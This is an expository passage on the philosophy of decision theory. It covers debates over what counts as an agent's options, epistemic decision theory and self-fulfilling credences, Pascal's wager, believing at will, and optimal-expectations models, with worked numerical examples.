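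In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) tests this answer with a man who can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would redirect his thoughts if he were about to choose the woodchipper. The man never considers the woodchipper, and buys the tickets. He ought to have invested, and the angel's presence doesn't excuse him. In a 2015 book, Hedden excused only agents whom a demon would prevent from choosing what looks best to them. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp who would prevent the man from investing. Jumping into the woodchipper when he could have bought lottery tickets would still be a serious failure of rationality.

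Koon's main argument requires only that a demon could be watching someone with the same mind as the agent, or that such a person could be about to die. It doesn't require a demon to be watching the agent.

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later, for instance under a bus she hasn't seen.
2. The duplicate can't take any of the options she seems to have, because even making a decision takes time.
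3. If an option must be something the agent is able to do, the duplicate has no options.
4. If people in the same mental state have the same options, the original agent has none either.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent at every moment, so nobody ever has any options.

Koon makes an exception for godlike beings who can act instantaneously. Counting more of the agent's mind than her beliefs and desires doesn't help, because the duplicate shares her whole internal mental state. In 2015 Hedden accepted that beings who need time to decide fall short of ideal rationality. But Koon concludes that they have no options, which is much harder to accept.

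Koon keeps the ability constraint and gives up supervenience. Without the ability constraint, the theory could require people to cure cancer last Tuesday. Koon also thinks Hedden misread the case of the two Janes. The trouble comes from Twin Jane's false belief that she can cross, and would remain even if Jane didn't exist. The case shows that we would like agents to always know their options, but they can't if options depend on abilities and abilities depend on what is about to happen.

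Without supervenience, Koon sees little reason to restrict options to decisions. On Koon's account, an option specifies what the agent will do over a short interval with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. This gives the agent an enormous number of options, but so would counting every decision she could make about how to move. Koon admits that the account has an awkward consequence. If the imp's victim freely buys lottery tickets while believing he could have invested, he has taken his best available option and done as he ought.

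### Ways to keep the agent's perspective

Hedden's revisions came five years before Koon's paper, so they don't address the argument from the duplicate. Other philosophers have proposed changes that bear on it. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, holds that options are typically decisions the agent is certain she can make, and that she ought to do as much as she can of the best one. Her limited abilities then restrict what she ought to do rather than which options she has, so the duplicate could have the same options as the original agent even though she can't complete any of them. When an agent doubts that she can make a decision, Mullen treats her options as counterfactuals, which are propositions about what would be true if something else were true. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, had already observed that an agent may be unable even to try to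 do something, and proposed applying decision theory to conditional policies instead of acts.

In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) suggest that options are tryings. They argue that anyone who tries to try to do something is already trying to do it, so no one can attempt to try and fail. Trying also requires less confidence than deciding does on Bratman's account. Someone asked to lift a rock with her mind can try, by staring at it and scrunching up her face, even though she knows it won't move. But treating options as tryings doesn't answer Koon, since the duplicate has no more time to try than to decide.

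Koon's defence of the ability constraint leaves room for a weaker constraint, which requires only that an agent would be able to take an option if nothing interrupted her deliberation. This would exclude curing cancer last Tuesday, which nobody could do even then. It would still count the duplicate's possible decisions as options, because she would have made a decision if the bus had missed her. However, the theory would then imply that the imp's victim ought to decide to invest, which he can't do.

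### Ability, Cover and Maximality

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz asks how to describe what an agent can do. He assumes that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour through an internal state he calls a decision. A decision is available to an agent if she would have made it had her beliefs or desires been suitably different. She can make a proposition true if some available decision would make it true.

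Schwarz then proposes three conditions on a list of an agent's options. Ability requires that the agent can make every option true. Cover requires that, for anything she can make true, the list includes an option that would make it true if she chose it. At a fork in the road, the list must include an option that would take her left and another that would take her right. Maximality excludes any option that another option entails. If she can raise her left hand or her right, "raise a hand" is not a third option.

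These conditions don't settle how much a description should include. Suppose a shrub has blueberries, but the person looking at it thinks they may be poisonous tutsan berries. She can make "I eat a blueberry" true, but that description is too specific, because its expected utility leaves out the risk of poison.

A description can also include too little. Suppose someone will be rewarded if she closes her eyes unintentionally and punished if she closes them intentionally. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she sensibly decides to keep them open. If they close anyway, it will probably be by accident. Suppose the probability of that is 90%, and that the reward has a utility of 10, the punishment −10 and keeping her eyes open 0. "I close my eyes" then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, which is higher than that of keeping them open. But if she chooses it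 for that reason, she will close her eyes intentionally and be punished.

Maximality helps if the list also contains "I close my eyes intentionally", because this entails "I close my eyes", which maximality then removes. But a list containing only "I close my eyes" and "I don't close my eyes" meets all three conditions and still leads to the wrong advice.

David Lewis proposed that options are the most detailed propositions the agent can make true at will, provided they exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Hedden thinks Jane's case refutes this definition. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, replies that the definition doesn't count fording the creek as an option. "Jane fords the creek" entails that she is strong enough to ford it, and equally detailed descriptions of her other acts would entail this too. To cover every possibility, her options would therefore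 have to include one on which she is too weak, and she can't make that true. The definition's real problem is that it leaves agents in cases like Jane's with no options.

### Against both acts and inner decisions

Schwarz considers a more promising condition: something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by deciding. This excludes eating the blueberry. It also excludes it when she is choosing between two berries and knows that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which. She can be certain that some available decision would lead her to eat the blueberry, but no decision would make her certain that she was eating it.

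Ordinary acts fail this test. Someone who decides to raise her arms can't rule out that her muscles have just stopped working. Counting "I raise my arms" as an option also makes it look attractive if she dreads paralysis, because the proposition entails that she isn't paralysed. But her dread is no reason to raise her arms.

Treating options as inner decisions solves only part of the problem. Schwarz borrows Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle. He can hold his body in thousands of slightly different ways. "He decides to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between them, so it violates Cover. A description of the exact forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he has no idea what those forces are. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact configuration, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to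 win it.

An agent also isn't always certain about her own decisions. She may be unsure exactly what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it. And Schwarz thinks the mere possibility of Frankfurt's demon shows that the decisions she can make depend on facts outside her mind, contrary to Hedden's view.

### Options that describe nothing

Jeffrey also proposed that an option is an assignment of probabilities to several possible acts. Schwarz applies this proposal to a robot whose central processor sends a signal to its wheels. Suppose the signal for "left" always works on a clear, dry floor, works half the time on a clear but slippery one, and never works against a wall. If the robot's credences in these conditions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its option is to move left with probability 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 and otherwise stay put. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery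 and its credences become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of moving left falls to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The proposal doesn't explain how the robot works out that these gambles are available to it.

Schwarz's solution is to give the robot a label, such as X, for each signal. The robot has a credence in X, and credences in other propositions given X, but X doesn't describe a movement, a decision or an electrical current. Choosing X makes the robot certain of X and sends the signal. The robot learns how likely choosing X is to move it left, and under what conditions, by observing what follows.

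He suggests that human choice has the same structure. Our options are primitive propositions that logically entail nothing about the ordinary world, so they can exclude one another without entailing anything the agent is unsure of. There can be an option for each of the marksman's adjustments, which satisfies Cover, and none entails another, which satisfies Maximality. When he chooses one, he can be certain of it without being certain that his arm will move. In the eye-closing case, the agent would evaluate the option that normally leads her to close her eyes on purpose, and she would expect the punishment. We can still write "eat the berry" in decision tables, because the difference rarely affects the advice.

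Jeffrey counted acts among the ordinary facts of nature, but on this account what an agent strictly chooses is not a fact about nature. Such labels may not be propositions. Schwarz is willing to stop calling them that, since the theory needs only objects to which the agent can assign probabilities.

Treating options as decisions rather than acts doesn't solve the problem of ability, because a demon can block the state that a label triggers. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets possible counterexamples aside. The problem arises even if an agent only suspects interference. Suppose she thinks a demon may strike her down before she can decide to turn left. Given that she does decide to turn left, the probability that the demon has stopped her is zero, so the calculation leaves out the danger, just as it left out drowning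 when Jane evaluated fording the creek.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz responds that an agent may have little use for such doubts. If she worried that she couldn't choose an option, we might advise her to try to choose it, but then she could worry about whether she could try. A designer might as well build a robot that assumes it can issue any of its motor commands. Schwarz concedes that neither robots nor people literally have choices that are always available and always known to be available, but he defends this picture as a fiction we may be unable to do without. This seems a reasonable way to model an agent, but it gives up Hedden's claim that the agent really can take every option on her list.

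### Bob's options

On all three accounts, Bob can't choose his confidence at the chasm. For Hedden, Bob's options are deciding to leap and deciding to stay. If he is sure to carry out his decision, his confidence c counts as a fixed fact, so, as before, he should leap only if c is above 0.8. Koon would count Bob's confidence as part of an option only if Bob could consciously control it the way he controls his muscles. Schwarz points out that a person can't adopt a belief by an act of will, even though a change in her psychology would produce it.

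The accounts differ over what Bob should do if c is 0.9 and a hidden demon would stop him from deciding to leap.

| Account | What Bob chooses between | What he ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden (2015 version) | Deciding to leap or to stay | Nothing, because the "ought" doesn't apply |
| Koon | Combinations of movements he can perform | Stay, if that is the best he can still do |
| Schwarz | Primitive options he associates with leaping and staying | Decision theory doesn't cover the case |

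Bob's decision can still affect his confidence. Suppose his confidence is 0.7 while he hesitates, but he expects that deciding to leap would steady him and raise it to 0.85 by the time he jumped. Deciding to leap is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, and he should do it. On Hedden's view, this effect counts in favor of the decision, just as God's punishment counted against one. On Schwarz's view, Bob would reach the same figure if he had learned that the option he associates with leaping tends to steady him. On both views, his confidence is a result of what he chooses, and he can't reach c = 1 unless something he can decide to do would raise it that far.

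## The view that beliefs are options

Bob can't choose his confidence at the chasm as he can choose whether to leap, but epistemic decision theorists evaluate it as if he could. They keep the decision table but replace the actions an agent might perform with the states of mind she might be in (*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011). Each row is a credence function, which assigns a credence to every proposition the agent has an opinion about. Each column is one way for those propositions to turn out true or false. Each cell records accuracy, meaning how close the row's credences are to the truth in that column.

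The view that beliefs are options doesn't require that people choose their beliefs. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, treats talk of "epistemic acts" as an analogy, which lets us evaluate someone's credences from the outside.

### The Brier penalty

The most popular measure of inaccuracy is the Brier penalty. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.7 in rain receives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition.

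Suppose Ann is 0.7 confident that it will rain. By her own lights, that credence has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A credence of 0.9 would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, so she can't expect to gain by exaggerating. In general, if rain has probability p, the expected penalty for a credence of q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on how predictable the weather is. The second is the gap between the credence and the probability, and it is zero when q = p. As long as the weather doesn't depend on what Ann believes, she can affect only the second term, so the best credence is the one that equals the probability.

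Measures with this feature are called strictly proper, and some natural measures lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, Ann would expect a penalty of 0.42 with a credence of 0.7 and only 0.3 with a credence of 1, so she would expect to do better by being certain of rain.

Strictly proper measures also provide an argument for the laws of probability. Savage's theorem could not rule out Ann's being 0.7 confident that she will hike and 0.6 confident that she won't. Those credences have a total inaccuracy of 0.45 if she hikes and 0.65 if she doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate either way, with totals of about 0.41 and 0.61. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that, if the measure is continuous and strictly proper, every credence function that breaks the laws of probability has an alternative that obeys them and is more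 accurate in every state of the world. No credence function that obeys the laws has such an alternative.

The method also applies to plain belief. Suppose believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood −2 and suspending judgment 0. Someone who is 65% confident of a proposition expects 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 from believing it, so she should suspend judgment. If a truth were worth 2 and a falsehood −3, she would expect 1.30 − 1.05 = 0.25 and should believe it. Two people with the same evidence and credences can therefore rationally differ in what they believe, because one of them minds error more relative to how much she values truth.

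### When the facts depend on the credence

These arguments assume that the columns don't depend on the rows, as Savage's theory required of acts. Greaves dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) and tried three versions of the theory on a series of cases. The evidential and causal versions treat having a credence as the act and apply evidential and causal decision theory to it. The deliberational version is also causal, but the agent keeps revising her weights as she learns which credence she is settling on. She stops only at a credence that she would still choose after taking into account that she is settling on it.

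In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. A credence of 0.8 gives her a chance of 0.2 and an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52. All three versions recommend a credence of 1/2, which has the lowest expected penalty, 0.25, and is the only credence that matches the chance it produces.

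In Bob's case, Leap, by contrast, his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. The gap between credence and chance is always zero, so the expected penalty at credence x is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at 0 and 1. If only accuracy counts, Bob should be certain that he will make it or certain that he will fall, and it doesn't matter which. The three versions agree on this case too.

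Greaves accepts this verdict, but Carr rejects it, using a case in which a reliable yoga teacher tells someone that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she'll do it. This news favors neither success nor failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. The person might also have good evidence, from experience or even brain scans, that she tends to stay unsure in such situations. And it would be odd for the same evidence to support both complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

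The versions give different recommendations when a belief is evidence about a fact but doesn't affect it. In Arrogance, Dean wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that people who suspect themselves of arrogance tend not to be arrogant, so that if he ends up with credence x, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x. The numbers are the same as Alice's, and the evidential version again recommends 1/2. But Dean's opinion doesn't change his character, so the causal version recommends keeping whatever credence he starts with. If he starts at 0.2 and notices that he has settled there, he should then think it 80% likely that he is arrogant. The deliberational version requires him to keep deliberating until he reaches 1/2.

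In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague is good at predicting what Charlie believes, and may have scrambled some files that Charlie has since read. The chance that the colleague scrambled them equals the credence he expected Charlie to have in his guilt. Everything in the files is true if they are intact, but if he scrambled them, each statement is as likely to be false as true.

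Suppose the files contain ten statements and the colleague always predicts correctly. If Charlie is certain that the colleague is guilty, the files are scrambled, and the best credence in each statement is 1/2, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If Charlie is certain that the colleague is innocent, the files are intact, and the only penalty is 1 for being wrong about the colleague. The evidential version therefore recommends believing that the colleague is innocent. The causal version does not, because the colleague has already scrambled the files or left them alone, so denying his guilt would add 1 to the penalty without making the files more reliable.

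### The imps

In Greaves's hardest case, this correlation is causal. Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind and will use what they read to decide whether to come out. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out in a minute.

If Emily is certain that the child she sees in front of her is there, each of the ten other children has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence that each will come out is then also 1/2, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her only penalty is then 1, for her false belief about the child in front of her. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, her lowest expected penalty is 1 + 3x − 1.5x²,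 which rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1. She therefore does best by being certain that there is no child there.

Under the Brier formula, denying that the child is there makes the gap between credence and fact as large as possible for one proposition, but it also makes ten unpredictable events predictable. Emily gains no insight into the children. With only three children in the summerhouse, denial would add 1 to her Brier score and remove only 0.75, so the bribe would fail. But Konek and Levinstein note that a bribe of this kind is possible for any reasonable measure of accuracy.

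| Case | Evidential version | Causal version | Deliberational version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | Dean's starting credence | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | Believe he is innocent | Believe he is guilty | Believe he is guilty |
| Imps | Deny the child | Deny the child | Deny the child |

The deliberational version does best, but no version requires Emily to believe what she sees. Greaves concludes that the ordinary idea of rational belief may not fit a theory on which beliefs are rational because of the accuracy they lead to.

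One possible repair is to measure distance from the chances instead of from the truth, which removes the first term of the formula. Emily's penalty would then be 0 for believing her eyes and 1 for denying that the child is there. Every credence would be equally good for Bob. But a new bribe could reveal ten chances Emily doesn't know as a reward for misjudging one she does. Carr objects with another case, in which adopting any credence except 0.79 puts the chance 0.5 away from that credence, while adopting 0.79 makes the chance 0.79. The repair then favours 0.79, although nothing in the evidence supports the proposition to that degree.

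### Having a credence and coming to have it

Konek and Levinstein reply that the argument from Imps rests on confusing coming to have a credence with having it. They think we should judge coming to have a credence by its effects, like any other act, but judge the state of having it by how well it fits the world as it is. Only the evaluation of the state bears on whether an agent's beliefs are rational. The evaluation of the act is practical, even when the agent wants only accuracy.

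To evaluate Emily's credal state, Konek and Levinstein take her actual credences as given and ask whether others would fit her situation better. Suppose she has accepted the bribe, so that all ten children will come out. Her credences have an inaccuracy of 1, while credences that also acknowledged the child on the grass would have an inaccuracy of 0. She ought to prefer those credences to her own, so Konek and Levinstein count her as irrational, as they do any agent who ought to prefer other credences. If she instead believes that the child is on the grass and has a credence of 1/2 that each of the others will come out, no alternative fits better, and she is rational.

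In the decision table, Emily's actual credence is then part of the state, because it fixes the children's chances. The rows are pictures to compare with the world, not things she can bring about. If the Emily who took the bribe became certain of all eleven children, the ten would each have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would be 5.

The same test gives 1/2 as the only rational credence for Alice. It permits any credence for Bob, since whatever credence he has matches his chance.

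However, an Emily who is certain that there is no child doesn't expect to be more accurate by believing in one, because under a strictly proper measure every lawful credence function assigns itself the highest expected accuracy. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the chances she knows from her evidence instead of her own credences. They defend this rule by arguing that the corrected estimates have higher expected accuracy under every chance function compatible with her evidence. They admit that the rule isn't fully general, because another bribe could reward her for mistaken credences about the chances. So Emily fails the test partly because it already requires her estimates to respect her evidence.

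Their best independent argument is that the practical evaluation covers far too much. Building a particle accelerator, reading a sister's diary and choosing a breakfast cereal can all affect the accuracy of a person's beliefs. Skipping breakfast may make her less accurate, but it isn't an irrational belief. If we don't judge her beliefs by the effects of breakfast, there is no obvious reason to judge them by the effects of adopting a credence. They add that "adopting" a credence may not be a single act. Emily might have two ways of talking herself into denying that the child is there, only one of which brings the other children out.

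Their argument from direction of fit, on which a belief gets no credit for having made itself accurate, is less secure. Marxen points out in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future* that the argument doesn't show that we should ignore a belief's effects when deciding which belief to have. Suppose a car trader can acquire either a new car or a used one with the same market price today, but the new car will lose value as soon as the trader owns it. How a car came to have its price doesn't affect its value, but the trader should still consider how buying it will change its price.

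Konek and Levinstein answer a similar objection from Carr with an example about presents. One way to match a gift to a partner's wishes is to buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. Another is to pay attention and buy what she already wants. The pill may produce a better match, but it is a bad way to choose a present. They hold that good norms of belief likewise secure accuracy by fitting credences to the world rather than by fitting the world to credences.

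The example is persuasive because people care about what their partners want, and not only about whether the gift matches it. The corresponding idea about belief is that people should respond to the facts as they find them. That idea is plausible, and Anscombe's shopping list supported it long before philosophers discussed the imp cases, so the separation has an independent motivation as an account of belief. But the idea doesn't follow from the value of accuracy alone, so someone who set out to derive all the norms of belief from accuracy has to add the separation as a further premise.

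### What "expected accuracy" measures

Carr finds the same gap in the mathematics. Suppose Ann hears the yoga teacher's news while she is 0.5 confident that she will do the handstand. Under the formula most theorists have used, her expected penalty is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a credence of 1 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. So under this formula she should stay at 0.5.

But Ann knows that if she were certain of succeeding, she would succeed, and her penalty would be 0. When someone knows the value of a quantity, her expectation of it should equal that value. So 0.5 can't be Ann's expectation of how inaccurate she would be if she were certain. It averages over cases in which she fails despite being certain of success, and she knows those can't happen.

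The usual dominance argument for the laws of probability has the same problem, because it compares credence functions in every possible world, including worlds where the agent doesn't have them. Carr concludes that the formula evaluates abstract functions from propositions to numbers, not anyone's beliefs.

Beliefs about one's own beliefs are another example. Suppose Ann thinks it 50% likely that tomorrow she will have a credence of 0.7 in rain. If she does have that credence and is certain that she has it, her certainty is perfectly accurate. Yet the usual formula gives an expected penalty of 0.5 to having the credence and being certain of it, and only 0.25 to having the credence and being 50% sure of it.

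Theorists could use an ordinary expectation instead, but they would then lose the norms they hoped to establish. Ann would have to be certain either that she will do the handstand or that she won't. This would violate conditionalization, because she has learned nothing that favours either answer. She could also have to violate the laws of probability. In a variant that Carr bases on work by Michael Caie, Ann will do the handstand exactly when her credence that she will is no higher than 0.5. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 that she will succeed and 0 that she won't, which has an inaccuracy of 0.25. The best pair of credences that obeys the laws of probability, 0.5 and 0.5, has an inaccuracy of 0.5.

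Carr would keep the usual formula and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy, but the formula would then need a new justification. Konek and Levinstein's account at least offers a way to interpret the formula. We can ask how well a different record would have matched the shopper's basket, even if no detective wrote it. It is harder to explain why Ann should care about the answer when she knows that having the other belief would have changed the basket.

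In response to cases like Caie's, Joyce also proposed judging acts separately from states, so that an agent might do well to adopt incoherent credences and still be open to criticism for having them. Carr argues that this doesn't help with the handstand case. Once Ann is certain that she will succeed, her credence is lawful and true, so there is nothing wrong with her state. The only possible complaint is that she changed her mind without evidence. But the rule of maximising accuracy recommends exactly that change, so the approval and the criticism both apply to it.

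### Everyday self-fulfilling beliefs

Richard Pettigrew thinks it is rational to accept the bribe in Imps. He thinks people find this irrational because they rely on the simple rule that credences should fit the evidence, which works well except in bizarre cases. Marxen replies that credences influence their own accuracy all the time. In one example, Friedrich knows from his records that a given day at the office has about a 40% chance of being terrible. He also knows that whenever he is certain a day will be terrible, he becomes depressed and it is terrible. Being certain that it will go well doesn't help much.

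A credence of 0.4 gives Friedrich an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Certainty that the day will be terrible has a penalty of 0. A theory on which he should have whichever credence is most accurate, given that he has it, therefore requires him to be certain. It would also require him to be nearly certain of whatever else a terrible day would bring.

Someone might suspect that this only seems wrong because misery is bad for Friedrich. Marxen therefore adds a case with almost no practical stakes. A person has no reason to expect a loud noise, but if he were certain of one he would shout across the room to warn his partner, and so make one. It would still be irrational of him to be certain. (Practical rewards for believing something raise a separate question.)

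Joyce's other proposal deals with Imps but not with Friedrich. It requires that the agent could go on using a recommended credal state after adopting it. If Emily took the bribe, the evidence in front of her would immediately favour believing that the child is there, so the bribed state fails this test and can't count against believing her eyes. Friedrich's certainty passes, because once he has it the day really will be terrible.

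Konek and Levinstein's test does better, since it doesn't require Friedrich to be certain. At 0.4 his credence matches the chance, and no other state fits the situation better. But certainty would also match the chance it produced, so Friedrich would still pass the test if he talked himself into despair. To criticise him for doing that, we need a norm about changes of belief as well as one about states. Carr appeals to conditionalization, which is a norm of the first kind.

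If accuracy is a goal, it is also unclear why only present accuracy should count. In another of Marxen's cases, Tamara is a physicist who receives compelling evidence that her son has committed a terrible crime. She knows that if she believed it, despair would stop her from writing a grant proposal that would probably let her answer many of her research questions, so one false belief now would probably lead to many accurate ones later. Accuracy theorists usually evaluate only the credences an agent has at the time, which avoids the conclusion that Tamara should ignore the evidence. But Marxen argues that someone who really treated accuracy as a goal would have no reason to ignore future accuracy, just as a person saving for retirement doesn't consider only the coming month.

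### Dividing the project

In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) distinguish epistemic decision theory from epistemology, which they think have been conflated. On their view, epistemic decision theory takes an agent's credences and epistemic values as given and works out which credences would serve those values. Epistemology is more substantive and can hold that her values are bad, or that some beliefs are off limits whatever she wants. They compare this to the difference between decision theory and ethics. Decision theory advises a committed murderer to kill, but this is no objection to it, because it isn't meant to evaluate his aims.

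This distinction differs from the one between acts and states. In their example, Clara, an atheist scientist, could win a grant only by sincerely becoming a Christian, and she knows that the grant would lead her to many true beliefs. Epistemic decision theory may recommend conversion, since Clara would get more of what she epistemically wants, but epistemology can still forbid it because her evidence supports atheism. Emily's bribe is then no longer a counterexample, as long as advice about how to get accuracy isn't taken to settle everything about what she should believe.

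Blackwell and Drucker also reject the assumption that the Brier penalty or another proper measure must be right for everybody. If the theory concerns an agent's own values, she may care about truth in a way that no proper measure captures. Another of their arguments applies even when beliefs don't influence the facts. Suppose someone makes a slip in responding to evidence and ends up with a credence of 0.9, where the method she endorses would have given her 0.6. When she notices, she should surely correct it. But calculated from her credence of 0.9, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for keeping that credence and 0.18 for moving to 0.6. If we treat her credences as options and score them this way, we have to advise her to keep the mistake.

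Blackwell and Drucker argue that she can update on noticing the slip, as she would on any new evidence, only if she already had the right conditional credences about what to believe after such a slip. They add that a rational person needn't have considered that possibility. The theory could assume an idealised person who had, but it would then apply to far fewer people.

Their division limits the accuracy argument for the laws of probability. That argument was supposed to apply to everyone, and it relied on a proper measure of accuracy. If agents can choose the measure, the argument doesn't apply to people who value accuracy differently. The laws may still hold, but Blackwell and Drucker think they need support from outside epistemic decision theory, as does the judgment that Emily should believe there is a child in front of her.

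## Whether an agent controls her own attitudes, now and later

Accuracy theorists can score Bob's credences as if they were options without supposing that he chooses them. Someone advising Bob can't, because a row for "be certain of success and leap" is no use to him unless he can make himself certain. So an attitude belongs among an agent's options only if she can adopt it. That may depend on whether it is a belief or an intention, and on whether she would have it now or next month.

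### Pascal's wager

The best-known table with a belief in its rows comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's notes for his *Pensées* (1670). Pascal argued that a person should bet on God's existence, which he didn't try to prove, because the possible gain is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his main argument as follows, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values.

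| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the agent's credence that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), where f₁ is the finite utility of wagering for God if God doesn't exist. This is infinite as long as p is above zero, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. So she should wager for God even if she thinks the chance that God exists is one in a million.

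Critics have disputed nearly every entry in this table, but Pascal himself saw a problem with the rows. His imagined reader complains that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same trouble, by taking holy water, having masses said and acting as if he believed, until the passions that block belief grow weaker. The reader can do all of this at will. "Wager for God" then means adopting a way of life that tends to produce belief, and the belief is a result he hopes for.

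Changing the rows in this way creates a problem if the reward is infinite. Suppose that going to mass gives someone a 60% chance of coming to believe, that going out for a hamburger instead gives him a 1% chance, and that God rewards only belief. Both acts then have infinite expected utility, because any positive chance of an infinite reward does. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek have objected on these grounds that Pascal's premises don't favour wagering for God over anything else a person might do. A large finite reward would avoid this problem. If the reward were worth a million and the probability p that God exists were 0.01, mass would be worth 6,000 and the hamburger 100, leaving aside the other costs and benefits. A follower of Pascal could also say that God would reward a sincere effort to believe even if it failed, in which case the reader could be sure of doing what God rewards.

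### Believing at will

In "Deciding to Believe", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody could believe something just by deciding to. People can't blush at will either, but it is easy to imagine someone who could. Williams thought that belief was different, because the very idea of believing at will makes no sense. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, quotes his argument, which runs roughly like this:

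1. A belief purports to represent how things are.
2. If Ann could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire one whether or not it was true.
3. If she knew that she had acquired it this way, she couldn't regard it as a belief.
4. So she could never know, of any belief she has, that she acquired it at will.
5. But if she had this ability she would have to know it, and she couldn't know it if she always had to think that she had never used it.

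Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something because the belief would be good to have, and then forget that they did so. They can do it only when they already have some evidence for the belief and it doesn't clash too badly with their other opinions. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, but he can never remember having willed any belief he now holds. This seems to refute step 5, since a person can know he has the ability without knowing of any particular time he used it.

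Bennett still thought that Williams's conclusion was right, and so does Hieronymi, whose argument begins by distinguishing two kinds of reason for a belief. Some reasons bear on whether the belief is true, as the butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. Hieronymi calls these constitutive, because anyone who finds them convincing thereby has the belief. Extrinsic reasons bear only on whether the belief would be good to have. If believing the butler innocent would save Ann's life, she has an extrinsic reason to believe it, but she can be fully convinced that the belief would be good to have and still think he did it.

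Two kinds of control correspond to these reasons. Ann has evaluative control over a belief because she changes it by reconsidering the question it answers. If she learns that she has to drive to the airport at rush hour, she can change her mind about how long the drive will take just by thinking about it again. She has managerial control over a belief when she acts to change it, as she would act to move a coffee cup. If she can't sleep because she is worried that her friends didn't get home safely through a storm, wanting to sleep is a reason to telephone them, but only their answering can convince her that they are home. Sometimes she can change the facts instead. If she has a reason to believe that the lights are on in her office, she can walk over and switch them on.

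It follows that no one can exercise evaluative control for extrinsic reasons. To believe that the butler is innocent, Ann must settle whether he is innocent, and she can't settle that question with considerations she thinks have no bearing on it. Such considerations can at most move her to bring the belief about. Hieronymi holds that the Credamites do this too, only faster. If a Credamite's power failed him one day, he would intend to make himself believe that the butler is innocent, but no one could yet ask him for evidence about the butler. The number of steps makes no difference, since cooking dinner takes many steps and is still an ordinary voluntary action.

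This gives a general justification for Pascal's revised rows. "Believe that p" is not an option for Ann, but "bring myself to believe that p" can be if she has a way to do it.

### Beliefs chosen for the pleasure they give

Economists have put beliefs in the rows without asking how anyone would adopt them. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the observation that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Optimism therefore makes Ann happier now, but it also leads her to make worse decisions. In the simplest version of the model she acts to maximise expected utility as she sees it, and her beliefs are the ones that maximise her average well-being over two periods. Leaving out the discount for time, this is

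W = ½ × (expected utility by her own beliefs) + ½ × (expected utility by the true probabilities)

The first term is the pleasure of anticipation and the second is how things will go on average. Suppose Ann owns shares that will be worth 10 if a firm succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the true chance of success is 0.5. She could also borrow money to buy more, gaining another 10 if the firm succeeds and losing 50 if it fails. She will borrow if her credence in success is above 5/6.

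| Ann's credence in success | Does she borrow? | What she expects | True expectation | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | No | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 13 | −15 | −1 |
| 1 | Yes | 20 | −15 | 2.5 |

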